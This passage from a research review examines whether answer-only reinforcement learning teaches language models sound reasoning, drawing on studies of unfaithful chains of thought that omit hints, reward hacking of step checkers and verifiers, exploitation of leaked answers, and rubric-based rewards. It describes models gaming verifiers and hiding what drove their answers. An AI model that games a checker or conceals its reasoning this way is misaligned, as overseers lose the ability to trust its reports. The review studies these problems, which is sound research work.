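| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. In the rest, about three in ten, the written reasoning left out a cause of the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

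These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the other cases to three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of the difference is probably due to reasoning that mentions the professor without stating that the opinion decided the answer.

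The wording of the hints may matter too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an earlier study with the same six kinds of hint, found 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, and that the model or the standard of judgement may also have changed.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did, so someone who reads only the final response would miss most of the mentions.

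Young's study shows that written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. It doesn't show that outcome-only rewards cause this, because it doesn't compare the models before and after training. The hints also pointed to wrong answers, so using them would have earned no reward from a program that checked the answer.

### Settling early without taking a shortcut

Models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that, on a group of hard benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's predicted answer had changed for the last time. Some of that text may be useful checking that happens to confirm the answer.

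How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short to get early answers, trained a probe to predict the final answer from the models' internal activations, and had another language model read the reasoning so far and say whether it had reached an answer.

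On the easier set, which mostly tests factual recall, the early answers and the probe were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast was very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. In a family of models based on DeepSeek-R1, the largest settled on an answer earlier than the smaller ones. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to its greater stored knowledge.

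Recalling a fact is a good way to answer a factual question. A model that settles early on its answer to such a question is not taking a shortcut, even if the paragraphs that follow misleadingly read like deliberation.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write instead of the answer it has settled on. On a synthetic reasoning task, just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. This doesn't overturn Boppana and colleagues' results, because the final answer was easier to detect in a different model and task, and because Boppana and colleagues' early-answer test doesn't use a probe.

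A model can settle on a mathematical answer early because it has actually worked it out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Adding filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised this to 51%. The filler contains no information about the problem, so the gain suggests that the model used the extra tokens for internal computation.

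It isn't clear what that computation is. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found gains from filler, but notes that inserting tokens also changes token positions and the model's attention patterns. Extra processing might also help a model retrieve a memorised answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that memory could affect such results, because its tests include some factual recall. It also attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so internal computation more plausibly explains answers to easy problems than to hard ones.

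A model might therefore settle on 1/4 as soon as it sees 16/64 because it has divided correctly, remembered the answer or cancelled the 6s internally. The written reasoning would have low causal importance in all three cases. Changing the numbers, for example to 13/34, would help tell them apart.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues made this kind of change when they removed or replaced the planted number, which showed that the model was using the shortcut. A high TRACE score alone would not have shown this. They note that TRACE is unsuitable for problems a model can solve in a single pass or guess from the context, because the reasoning then contributes little to the answer even if nothing in the problem gives it away.

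Yu and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on their low-scoring tasks. They say the model learns shortcuts that avoid step-by-step execution, for example when it manipulates matrices. But rotating a small matrix only moves each number to a new position, and a network might learn to do that correctly without writing anything down. The copies of the model that answered immediately show that it can learn these tasks without written reasoning, but not whether it learned a valid procedure or a pattern that would fail on a different kind of matrix.

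## When does rewarding only the answer teach sound reasoning?

Training that rewards only the answer can make a model's reasoning sounder. The best evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who checked solutions from before and after such training, whereas the audits of finished models checked only solutions from after it. Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the training problems, especially on whether the model can already solve some of them by reasoning.

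### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues were responding to a puzzling result about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found that trained models beat their base models with one attempt each, but that the base models catch up, and sometimes do better, with many. They suggested that a base model can already write every correct solution, and that training only helps it find one in fewer attempts.

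But a model that gets hundreds of attempts at a problem may hit the right answer by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer and its reasoning are both correct. Suppose a model writes G responses to a problem, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and sound reasoning. Then

pass@k = 1 − (G − C choose k) / (G choose k)

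CoT-Pass@k = 1 − (G − D choose k) / (G choose k)

In each case, the fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random include no success. In the earlier example, two of the four responses to 16/64 have the right answer, and one of those two has sound reasoning. With k = 2, pass@k is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, while CoT-Pass@k is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The researchers mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, checked each solution three times, and the researchers calculated results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks.

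The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain that lead.

Training did not help in every case. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could also solve most problems soundly given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers that aren't whole numbers. A 7B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained little on AIME when given many attempts, even when only sound solutions counted. Wen and colleagues suspect that it had already learned most of what answer rewards could teach it.

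One of the base model's lucky answers shows why the measure matters. The problem was to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and answered 480, which is correct. But a square on this hyperbola has BD² = 960. The model got 480 only because it also put a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal. That point is too far from the origin by a factor of √2.

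The judge's mistakes matter more as k, the number of attempts, grows. Suppose a model gets 51 right answers in 1,024 attempts, all through unsound reasoning, and a single check wrongly passes 2% of unsound solutions. The chance that at least one of the 51 passes is 64%. Requiring two of three checks to agree would cut this to about 6% if the checks erred independently, but a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again. The trained model writes more right answers to hard problems, so such mistakes have more chances to raise its score. Wen and colleagues inspected by hand cases where the judge had rejected all of a model's few right answers, which tests for wrongful rejections but not for unsound solutions that passed.

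### How reasoning changed during training

CoT-Pass@K can rise even if right answers are no more likely to have sound reasoning. Suppose accuracy doubles from 20% to 40%, and half the right answers have sound reasoning both before and after. The share of all responses that are both right and sound then doubles too, from 10% to 20%. The share of right answers with sound reasoning, D/C, is more informative here because it stays at 50%.

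Wen and colleagues measured this share while repeating the DAPO training. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with more than 50% in the original. The average share rose steadily on the training problems, including those the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, the proportion of responses with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps, each comprising 16 updates to the model.

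This is direct evidence that false positives can become rarer under an outcome-only reward. It fits the same paper's theorem, which predicts this when correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to reach the right answer. It also fits the increase in causal importance on competition mathematics and the mostly falling rates of solution hacking in newer models.

The improvement was incomplete, however. After 400 steps, the model almost always got the right answer to most of the training problems it had mastered, but for the median problem only about 70% of those right answers had sound reasoning. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is right, and at 99% accuracy, 85% of groups of 16 contain no wrong answer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) identifies this lack of signal as the reason training stalls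 on problems a model has mastered. Wen and colleagues conclude that answer rewards alone may be unable to remove the remaining flaws.

They also tested the quality of the reasoning without relying on a judge. They fine-tuned new copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of the training, then measured the copies' accuracy on AIME. Copies trained on later solutions were more accurate, and a copy trained on the finished model's solutions came close to that model's single-attempt accuracy. The trend held even for solutions in which the judge had found errors. This suggests that the later solutions contained more useful reasoning, though accuracy on AIME doesn't measure whether the copies' own reasoning was sound.

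### Why one model's verified score levelled off

A result in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* looks much less encouraging. The researchers trained a Qwen3-4B model by rewarding only the answer, then measured its verified pass@k, which requires a sound solution as well as a correct answer. On AIME 2024, verified pass@k levelled off at around k = 64 and was 26.7% at k = 1,024, equivalent to eight of the 30 problems. Ordinary pass@k was 31.2 percentage points higher.

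The flat curve means that sound solutions to the other 22 problems were extremely rare. If the model had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem soundly in one attempt, it would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. For most of the 22 problems, its chance per attempt must have been well below 0.1%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues measured how reasoning changed during training, while the Qwen3-4B study has no verified score for its base model, so it can't show such a change. The shares of sound reasoning are also fairly close. Human annotators judged the reasoning sound in 62% of the 4B model's right answers, compared with the median of about 70% in Wen and colleagues' run, although the latter comes from training problems.

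Even so, several differences could explain why one model kept a clear lead over its base model while the other levelled off so early.

Both studies used AIME 2024, so the benchmark doesn't explain the difference in results. The number of training steps isn't a convincing explanation either, because the 4B model trained for 200 steps and Wen and colleagues saw improvement within 20. Longer training might still have raised the 4B model's score further.

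The judges do differ. For the 4B model, the judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, prompted to look for errors, logical flaws and imprecise points. In a comparison with human verdicts on AIME solutions, it wrongly rejected 8 of the 42 that humans had accepted. Such rejections would lower verified pass@k mainly on problems with only one or two sound solutions, because a problem counts as solved if any of its solutions passes. Gemini also wrongly passed 1 of 29 unsound solutions, an error that raises the score at large k. Strictness therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the 31.2-point gap. Gemini also passed solutions to many more problems when the researchers trained the same base model with a reward for its steps, so the judge wasn't what limited the score to 26.7%.

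The model and its training conditions are more plausible explanations. Wen and colleagues' model has eight times as many parameters as the 4B model, so its base model may have reasoned soundly more often, giving the reward more sound reasoning to reinforce. An 8B version of the smaller model showed the same general pattern as the 4B version, but 8B is still small.

The 4B model could also write no more than 4,096 tokens per response during training. A sound derivation that runs out of space earns no reward, while a quick guess always fits. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000, the share of problems that counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. A tight limit can therefore make sound reasoning fail on problems that the model could otherwise solve. Because the two studies differ in model size, response limit and training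 problems, we can't tell how much each contributes.

### What the right-data theorem proves

Ran-Milo and colleagues use the two-chain task described earlier to isolate the effect of the training problems. The model must find the end of the chain it starts on. Each chain has n points, and the model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain.

A problem is easy if the starting point is near the end of its chain. Let c be the share of training problems that start within some fixed number of steps of the end. If c is above zero, the theorem guarantees that every step the model writes will be a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time of order

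n² / (c × ε²)

Halving the share of easy problems doubles the bound on training time, and doubling the length of the chains quadruples it. The proof requires all the other training problems to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is unnecessary, and their experiments work without it.

A companion theorem covers training sets in which every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length, n, from the end. The model's behaviour then stays within ε of where it began for a time of at least ε² × e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant. This bound grows exponentially with n, so training on long chains would take impractically long.

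An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so it has a 50% chance of being rewarded. Suppose that the model jumps 20% of the time and otherwise steps forward. From three steps away, it has a 51% chance of finishing without a jump, and its average reward is about 0.76. From 30 steps away, the chance is about 0.1% and the average reward is 0.5006. If the model jumped slightly less often, its average reward would rise noticeably from three steps away but hardly at all from 30. But the model uses the same parameters for every step, so what it learns near the end of a chain also works further back.

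The theorem assumes exact gradients and a one-layer network that already prefers stepping forwards to stepping backwards, so training strengthens an ability that is weakly present from the start. Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the other simplifications in small experiments and got the same pattern. One network trained only on problems that needed at most four steps solved every test problem, including those that needed 11.

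### Training on easy and hard equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on ordinary language models. Each problem is a shuffled list of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1, and sums wrap around so that 1 + 1 = 0. For example, if x = 1, y = x + 1 and z = x + y, then y = 0 and z = 1. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the variable the model must find.

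They trained two models using GRPO, with a reward for the final answer and for following the output format. Only the mix of problems changed. The table gives accuracy on problems with chains of 14 equations.

| Chain lengths in training | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Since the answer is always 0 or 1, guessing is right about half the time. The models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing useful about them. Models trained on chains of at most nine equations did far better on chains of 14 than models trained only on chains of 14.

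A mixed training set is both easier and more varied, so the researchers ran another comparison to separate the two effects. They trained Qwen on three levels of difficulty each time. Its accuracy on level 15 was 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Easy problems therefore help apart from the variety they add. They aren't enough alone, though, because models trained only on very easy equations also failed on the hardest ones.

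This clearly shows that the same answer reward can teach a working method or fail to, depending on the problems. There is also some evidence that the method was sound. On a simpler version of the task with a single chain, GPT-5.1 classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back to a known value and then calculating forwards. It assessed only the strategy, not the arithmetic, but the two full solutions printed in the paper, one from each model, are correct at every step. Guessing can't explain the high scores, because a model that guesses whenever it can't derive the answer would have to derive about 92% of the answers to reach 96.2% accuracy.

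Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that this is one narrow kind of mathematics. Also, no shortcut gets the right answer to these equations more often than a coin toss would, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a shortcut works most of the time.

### Which problems make shortcuts pay

In the earlier two-path example, training favours whichever path reaches the right answer more often. Developers can't directly set how often each path succeeds, but their choice of problems affects both rates.

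Guessing works better when there are few possible answers. A derivation that gives the right answer 30% of the time is right less often than a random guess between two answers (50%), but more often than one among four (25%). Guessing also compares better with reasoning when problems are long. Suppose a model solving the 0-or-1 equations makes a slip in 20% of its steps, and its final answer is still right half the time after one or more slips. Working through a two-step problem then gives the right answer 82% of the time, which is 32 percentage points better than guessing. Working through a 14-step problem gives the right answer 52% of the time, only 2 points better, so the reward favors reasoning over guessing much less.

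Programming problems are at the other extreme because a program has to run and pass its tests, so Wen and colleagues treat ordinary pass@k as reliable for code. They found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with verifiable rewards, stayed ahead of the model it started from on most versions of a coding benchmark, even with many attempts per problem.

Repeated templates make it easier to earn rewards with rules that depend on wording. If 90% of the training problems that mention "altogether" require addition, a model can earn a reward on most of them by adding the numbers without working out what the problem asks. That rule would earn less reward if more problems used the same wording but required a different operation. Leaked answers are an extreme case of this pattern. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO on data containing an implicit hint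 learned to exploit it and lost reasoning ability compared with a model trained on clean data. The researchers continued training until the reward exceeded the clean model's, so the experiment shows the damage after a model has found a shortcut but doesn't measure how often models find one.

Problems that are too hard for the model also favour shortcuts, because lucky guesses can then make up most of its right answers, as in the earlier guessing example. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in tasks where a model must work out a general rule. The GPT-5 family and Olmo3, which the paper classes as RLVR-trained, took more shortcuts as the tasks became more complex, while models without such training took none. The two groups differ in many other ways, but the paper also describes a controlled training run with a checker that accepted shortcuts. During that run,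 the model increasingly produced answers that passed this checker but failed a stricter one.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

Several experiments from 2026 keep the algorithm and the reward the same and vary only the difficulty of the problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO training on a full problem set, on medium problems, which the model sometimes solves, and on hard problems only. It reports scores averaged over several mathematics benchmarks.

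| Model | All problems (%) | Medium only (%) | Drop with hard only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.63 | 38.08 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.68 | 47.64 | 11.24 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 20.81 | 21.29 | 1.07 |

Training on medium problems raised the average scores by less than a point, which could easily be noise. Training on hard problems lowered the averages of the two Qwen models by much more. The paper attributes these drops to "weak or misleading" signals from problems that the model never solves. Shortcuts could be part of the cause, but the scores don't distinguish a model that has learned to guess from one that has learned very little.

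Training on hard problems can also help. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), it significantly increased the range of problems that a model could solve when given many attempts, whereas training on the full set mainly improved performance on problems the model already found easy. Extending the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered single-attempt accuracy because the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy problems. Together with Ran-Milo and colleagues' results, these findings favour mixing easy and hard problems over training on only one kind.

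A developer can't choose that mixture once and use it for every model. *MagicBeanStalk* compares GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems that the smaller model didn't always solve. Changing only the model moved almost a third of the problems from one category (never, sometimes or always solved) to another. A problem that encourages reasoning in one model may therefore encourage guessing in another, and its category can also change as a model improves during training.

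These difficulty experiments count right answers but don't check the reasoning. The wider range of solved problems in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* could therefore include some solved by luck. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K because pass@k has the same weakness.

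## Does rewarding the steps remove the shortcuts?

Rewarding the steps of a solution can make a model's reasoning sounder, but unsound solutions remained in the experiments that checked for them. A trained model usually judges the steps, and a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared supervising the answer with supervising the steps on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters. To train some versions on answers alone, they had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem and fine-tuned it on the ones with the right answer, for up to five rounds. They trained other versions to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, which is a simple way of supervising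 the steps.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. After each step, their outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right, while their process reward model, trained on human labels, predicted whether the steps so far were right. Annotators read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly and checked every step for major mistakes.

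| Training | Selection | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions, then answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
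| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The first two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained only on answers had faulty steps nearly twice as often. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. If a fault counts only when both annotators found it, the rate is 7.9% for the model trained only on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

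The third row is the most useful for judging the answer reward. Training on human solutions and then rewarding correct answers reduced wrong answers but left the rate of faulty steps about the same. When the outcome reward model selected the solutions, adding the answer reward lowered that rate slightly, from 4.4% to 3.7%. The answer reward didn't noticeably damage sound reasoning that the model had already learned, which fits Yu and colleagues' later finding that a few expert solutions change what answer-only training reinforces.

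Uesato and colleagues were surprised by how well the outcome reward model worked. Although it learned only from final answers, its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. A wrong step in a short word problem usually makes the answer wrong, so predicting a right answer may come close to checking the steps. The researchers caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset. On problems where bad reasoning often reaches the right answer, the model's scores would probably agree less with human judgments of the steps.

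When training started from human solutions, using the reward models' scores gave faulty-step rates of 3.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.8% with the process reward model, so the human step labels brought no clear advantage. Without human solutions, training on the outcome reward model's scores gave a rate of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training on the answers themselves.

Lightman and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected human labels for individual steps on the harder MATH problems. They found that a process reward model was considerably better than an outcome reward model at picking correct solutions. But they used it to choose among solutions from a fixed model, so they did not test what happens when a policy trains on the scores.

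### A theorem about step rewards

Chen and colleagues argue in their Theorem 3 that step rewards remove shortcuts altogether. A shortcut leads straight from the problem to the answer, so it doesn't help the model write the steps in between. If some of those steps are bound to fail a check, a policy that relies on the shortcut can't be optimal.

Suppose each solution has five steps and earns a reward of 1 for each valid step. A sound solution earns 5, and a shortcut with at least one invalid step earns at most 4. As long as the model can write the sound solution, the policy that earns the most reward doesn't use the shortcut.

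The formal version has a flaw. It describes training as maximising

Σ_t I(Z_t; R_t)

where Z_t is the model's representation at step t, R_t records whether the step passes, and I is mutual information. This quantity measures how well the representation predicts the verdict, which is different from how often the step passes. If a model's steps always pass, R_t never varies and the sum is zero, its lowest possible value. The proof avoids the problem by switching to a different objective, the log-probability that each step passes.

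A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the shortcut fails the check, which depends on both the checker and the shortcut. With 16/64, a checker that treats striking out digits as invalid would catch "cancel the 6s". But a model could find 1/4 by cancelling and write out only the textbook division by 16. Every written step would be valid, so a perfect step-checker would give it full marks. The memorised rules in Chen and colleagues' experiment would also pass, because multiplying before adding is a valid step on any ordinary problem.

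Chen and colleagues accept that real checkers make mistakes, but say the theorem still holds as long as the policy's shortcuts and the checker's blind spots are "not perfectly aligned". They recommend using several different checkers. That condition seems too weak. Suppose a policy has ten ways of faking a step and the checker catches nine of them. The condition is met, but training will reinforce the tenth.

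The earlier two-path example shows how good the checker needs to be. An attempted derivation reached the right answer 30% of the time, and a shortcut 80% of the time. Suppose each step is now scored from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average step score plus 1 if the answer is right. Training favours the derivation only if its average step score is more than 0.5 higher than the shortcut's, which offsets its lower success rate.

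| Average step score, derivation | Average step score, shortcut | Total reward, derivation | Total reward, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In the second row, the checker scores the derivation clearly higher than the shortcut, but the shortcut still earns more total reward. A developer could give the step score more weight, though this would also increase the reward for fooling the checker.

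Chen and colleagues found that their models did much better on altered rules after process supervision, but they don't name the step checker, so we can't tell whether that experiment met the theorem's condition.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A model that marks solutions may do better if it knows what to look for in each problem. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* therefore uses a separate marking scheme for every training problem.

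Gemini-2.5-Pro first wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The prompt included a sample rubric for proving that four given points form a square. The sample awards 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could still be a rhombus. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and name specific things to check instead of vague qualities such as "rigor". The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

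Next, Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions by the small model and by Gemini itself. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these examples, so that it would read a problem, a rubric and a solution, write an analysis, and give a score from 0 to 10. They then improved this scorer through reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

A prediction of 7 where Gemini gave 4 would earn 0.7, for example.

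Finally, they trained the policy for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, using the scorer's mark as the reward. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same problems and training settings, but rewarded only the outcome. Because only the reward differed, the experiment is more informative than most comparisons of finished models.

The scorer is far from perfect. Its F1 score for detecting unsound solutions with right answers was 0.69, higher than the 0.55 of a prompted Qwen3-4B and the 0.38 of an existing process reward model. Still, 98.2% of the solutions it gave 0 were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those it gave 10.

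### What rubric training changed

On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts (verified pass@1,024) rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards, or from about 8 of 30 problems to about 19. Ordinary pass@1,024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. The gap narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3, so lucky answers still accounted for about a quarter of the ordinary score. An 8B model showed the same general pattern.

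The kinds of error also changed.

| Kind of false positive | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more checking. One example is the problem about reflecting and moving a point six times. The answer-trained model got the right answer by miscounting the rounds. The rubric-trained model worked out that two rounds bring any point back to its starting position, so six rounds do too. It then checked its answer round by round and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This slip is much less serious than the answer-trained model's miscount because the derivation was already complete.

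However, these counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. The researchers say that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected those solutions. But the rubric-trained model had been trained to get high marks, so more of its remaining miracle steps may be in the excluded solutions. The real reduction could be smaller than 71%.

Human labels for a smaller sample, with four responses per question, show a more modest improvement.

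| | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to humans | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound, according to humans | 152 | 153 |
| Share unsound, according to humans | 38% | 33% |
| Share unsound, according to Gemini | 46% | 45% |

The rubric-trained model wrote 53 more sound solutions, but almost the same number of unsound ones. A drop from 38% to 33% could be chance in a sample of this size. The researchers don't break down the human labels for the rubric-trained model by type of error, so these labels can't confirm the shift towards milder mistakes.

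Verified pass@1,024 can change a lot even when typical responses change little. Suppose a model's chance of solving a hard problem soundly in one attempt rises from 0.01% to 0.3%. Its chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 95%, although nearly all of its responses still don't solve the problem soundly. Rubric training clearly made sound solutions available on more problems, but there is much less evidence that it made a typical right answer more trustworthy.

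### Gemini as author, marker and judge

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the scorer, and judged the final results. The rubric-trained model might therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly, whether or not they are sound.

The human labels address part of this worry, because they show no sign that the rubric-trained model had learned to fool Gemini as a judge. Of the solutions that humans considered unsound, Gemini passed 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the answer-trained model. It wrongly rejected sound solutions from both models at about the same rate, 17% and 16%.

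Rare grading mistakes matter more over 1,024 attempts, as they did with Wen and colleagues' judge. But Gemini was more lenient with the answer-trained model, so these mistakes should have raised that model's score more, and they probably don't explain the gain.

The researchers also checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low. This shows that Gemini applied the rubrics accurately, but not that the rubrics contained the right criteria.

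Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that some of the improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from rewarding steps. The rubrics contain this much stronger model's knowledge of what each problem requires, and the answer-trained model received nothing comparable. The method also needs a model that can already solve the training problems, so it would be difficult to use at the limits of what models can do.

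### Rewards for stable reasoning

Two other methods try to reward good reasoning without a marking scheme or human labels. They measure how the parts of a response depend on one another, as Yu and colleagues did when they added causal importance to the reward.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, call their method Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization. They reason that a valid step should keep pointing to the same answer under small disturbances, while a lucky guess should be fragile. The model marks off its reasoning in short sections. At the end of each section, the algorithm takes the model's hidden state u, adds a little random noise to get ũ, and compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after. If these are q and q̃, the stability score is the average of

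exp(−‖q − q̃‖² / τ)

over several samples of noise, where τ is a constant. The score is 1 if the noise changes nothing, and it falls as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

A section could be stable just because it contains nothing useful, so they add a second score, the average of ‖ũ‖²/‖u‖², which should fall if the noise wipes out the representation. But they describe noise drawn independently in every direction, with an expected squared length equal to a fixed fraction α² of ‖u‖². The expected squared length of ũ is therefore (1 + α²)‖u‖², so the score is about 1 + α² for every section, useful or not. They report that both scores contribute to the results, which is hard to explain if the noise works as described.

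The remaining measure, stability, reflects confidence more than validity. After a model has written "cancel the 6s, leaving 1/4", it will probably give 1/4 a high probability, and a little noise won't change that. A valid derivation may be less stable halfway through, when the answer is still unsettled. The method adds these scores to the ordinary reward for a right answer, but divides that reward among the sections. In a response with five sections, a right answer adds 0.2 to each section's score. With the researchers' chosen weight of 0.8, a difference of 0.25 in stability also changes a section's score by 0.2.

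The method did improve accuracy. The table shows averages over six mathematics collections.

| Starting model | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | With the stability reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 60.3 | 60.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.3 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 69.6 | 71.8 |

These scores count only final answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give examples of better-organised reasoning, but their main results don't measure how often a right answer comes with an unsound solution.

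### Rewards for influential reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, reward a different property. They want the problem to influence the reasoning, and both of these to influence the answer. To measure the influence of text A on text B, they calculate

J = ∂s_B / ∂E(A)

where s_B is the log-probability of B and E(A) is the list of numbers that represents A's tokens inside the model. J describes how small changes to A would affect the probability of B. They calculate it for three links: problem to reasoning, reasoning to answer, and problem to answer, with an adjustment to remove the part that passes through the reasoning.

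Using these measurements directly as a reward led to reward hacking, and the policy's responses grew until they approached the limit of 2,048 tokens. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the tokens of A, which destroys its meaning but keeps its length and vocabulary. They repeated the measurement on the shuffled text and subtracted whatever pattern remained. With this correction, responses stayed well below the limit.

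The score for each link is the share of J's total squared size that lies in its single strongest direction. The reward combines the three scores with r, a measure of how similar the model's answer is to the reference:

reward = (0.7r^p + 0.1S₁^p + 0.1S₂^p + 0.1S₃^p)^(1/p)

The researchers set p to 0.2, so neglecting the links sharply lowers the reward. If r is 0.9 and all three link scores fall from 0.5 to 0.01, the reward drops from 0.76 to 0.34. An ordinary weighted average would fall only from 0.78 to 0.63.

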